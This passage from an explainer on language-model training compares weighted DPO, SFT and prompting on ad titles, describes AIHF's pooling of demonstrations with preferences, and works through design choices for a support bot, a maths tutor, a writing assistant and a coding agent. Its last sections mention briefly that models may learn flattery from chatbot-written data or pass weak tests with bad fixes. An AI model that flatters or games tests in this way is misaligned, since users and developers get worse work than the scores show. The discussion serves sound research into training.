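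A new title that is no better than the original will still win about half the time by luck. A pair therefore got full weight only if the same title also won in the parallel test, and half weight otherwise. Larger improvements also got more weight. Half of the lucky wins would repeat in the parallel test, so this check removes only part of the noise.

They then tested each method on a million products that weren't in the training data:

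| Method | Titles that beat the human-written one | Change in click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| SFT on each product's best title | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| DPO | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| Weighted DPO | 60.2% | +4.76% |

The three trained methods used the same click data, so their results are good evidence that learning from comparisons has a benefit beyond imitating the best titles. Meta's AdLlama trial couldn't show this. The gain from weighted DPO was smaller on the platform's full traffic, at 1.11%.

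The experiment doesn't compare DPO with PPO, so a reward model might have done better or worse. Chen and colleagues also discarded every case where the human-written title won, and those cases could have taught the policy which new titles to avoid.

This method suits advertising because the platform can show several titles for one product to thousands of people.

### Learning from demonstrations and preferences together

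A developer with both kinds of data can fit one reward model to all of it. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, introduced such a method, AIHF (alignment with integrated human feedback). With demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ and preference pairs $\mathcal{P}$, it maximises

$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{P}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

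where $\pi_\theta$ is the optimal policy for the reward $r_\theta$ under the KL-regularised objective. The first term is the one from maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, and the second is the Bradley-Terry fit. Setting $w=0$ gives ordinary RLHF. Training alternates between the policy and the reward model, as in the demonstration-only version, but each refit uses both datasets.

Li and colleagues argue that pooling demonstrations and comparisons, as AIHF does, is safer when one dataset is small. Suppose 60 of 100 demonstrations open with a diagnostic question, and annotators prefer the question in 4 of 5 comparisons with the only alternative. RLHF runs SFT first, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for the question. It then multiplies those odds by the 4-to-1 odds from the comparisons, so five comparisons raise the policy's rate of opening with the question from 60% to 86%. AIHF pools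 the counts and gets $(60+4)/(100+5)$, or 61%, because five comparisons add little to 100 demonstrations.

Pooling demonstrations with preference labels helps only if both measure the same thing. AIHF assumes that agents write a reply as often as people's preferences would predict. If the agents skip the question because they are in a hurry, the demonstrations reflect their haste, and 100 rushed replies can outweigh the annotators' labels.

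On RewardBench, AIHF raised the reward model's average score from 71.2% with preference data alone to 72.6%, and its reasoning score from 69.2% to 76.8%. Li and colleagues also found that a separate reward model scored AIHF policies with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters higher than RLHF policies trained on the same data. AIHF takes more compute, though, because it refits the reward model instead of training it once.

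### Preferences hidden in task data

Some of the "demonstrations" in these experiments are derived from preference labels. For the smaller AIHF policies, Li and colleagues used 10,000 answers that people had chosen over an alternative. Discarding the rejected answers removes the explicit comparisons, but the annotators' choices still determined which answers remain.

The same thing happens less visibly when a chatbot writes the demonstrations. Suppose its developer trained it from a model $\pi_0$ on a reward $r_h$ fitted to human preferences, with KL coefficient $\beta_h$. At the optimum, its answers follow $\pi_E\propto\pi_0\,e^{r_h/\beta_h}$. A second developer collects those answers and fits a discriminator to tell them from samples of another model, $q$. The ideal reward is then

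$$\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}=\frac{r_h(x,y)}{\beta_h}+\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}-\log Z(x)$$

If $q$ is the same as $\pi_0$, the middle term is zero, and the last term doesn't affect the optimal policy. The second developer has then recovered the original human-preference reward, apart from its scale, without collecting any comparisons. Real chatbots never reach the exact optimum and $q$ is usually a different model, so the recovered reward is imperfect, but it can still contain much of the preference information.

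This applies to much of the evidence for learning from demonstrations, because chatbots wrote the demonstrations used for SPIN, PARED and the larger AIHF experiments. PARED's helpfulness and harmlessness scores, which came from another language model, may carry human preferences in the same way. These results show that a developer can do without new preference labels, but not that the method would work if nobody had ever collected any.

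The support firm would face the same issue if it asked a chatbot to write its example replies. Its policy could pick up the chatbot's flattery or long-windedness along with its courtesy. Outcome labels are less affected, because a unit test's result doesn't depend on who wrote the program. A developer could find out how much a method depends on preferences picked up from another model by repeating the experiment with demonstrations written by people.

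### Four worked choices

Suppose a firm wants to train a support bot on an archive of tickets, each with one reply and a record of whether it resolved the ticket. DPO needs pairs of replies, so the firm can't apply it directly. It can run SFT on the resolved replies, fit a reward model to the whole archive to predict resolution, and train against that model with RLOO, stopping early. It should then test the resulting policy against plain SFT on real tickets. Detecting a rise in the resolution rate from 50% to 55% would take about 1,600 tickets for each policy. Resolution doesn't measure politeness or honesty about refunds, so it makes sense to also have agents compare a few thousand pairs of the policy's own replies. If the bot resolves more tickets but agents consistently dislike its replies, the firm should not deploy it on the resolution rate alone.

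For a mathematics tutor, a program can check final answers, so correctness doesn't need a learned reward. But a tutor that immediately gives the right answer may teach very little. The most relevant task data is whether the student can later solve a similar problem without help. To collect it, the developer would have to assign explanations at random, because stronger students will do better whatever the tutor writes. Until there are enough of these results, teachers' comparisons of explanations are the better training data for the reward model. The reward can be zero for any explanation with a wrong answer and use the teachers' preferences to rank the rest. Students' thumbs-up ratings are a poor substitute, since students may prefer a tutor that does their homework.

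For a **creative-writing assistant**, preference labels are clearly the better choice. Sales and page views depend on the author's fame and the cover as well as the prose, and no test can check whether a story is moving. The developer can start with SFT on good writing, then run DPO on readers' choices between the assistant's own drafts, collecting new comparisons after each round. Readers' tastes may conflict in the way A, B and C did, so it is worth recording who made each choice and perhaps training separate reward models for different groups. PPO becomes worth trying if a reward model can predict the choices of readers outside its training data.

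When a coding agent's tests are poor, the right choice depends on how they fail, so engineers should first review perhaps 100 passing and 100 failing attempts. If the tests accept bad fixes, the developer can still require fixes to pass and use engineers' comparisons to rank those that do. If the tests reject good fixes, requiring a pass would penalise correct work, and a reward model fitted to the same results would learn the same mistakes. Repairing the tests would then probably help more than changing the optimiser. If repair is too expensive, the developer can drop the worst tests from training and have engineers label the disputed attempts. Offline DPO on passing and failing programs is risky, given that it reduced the CodeContest score to zero.
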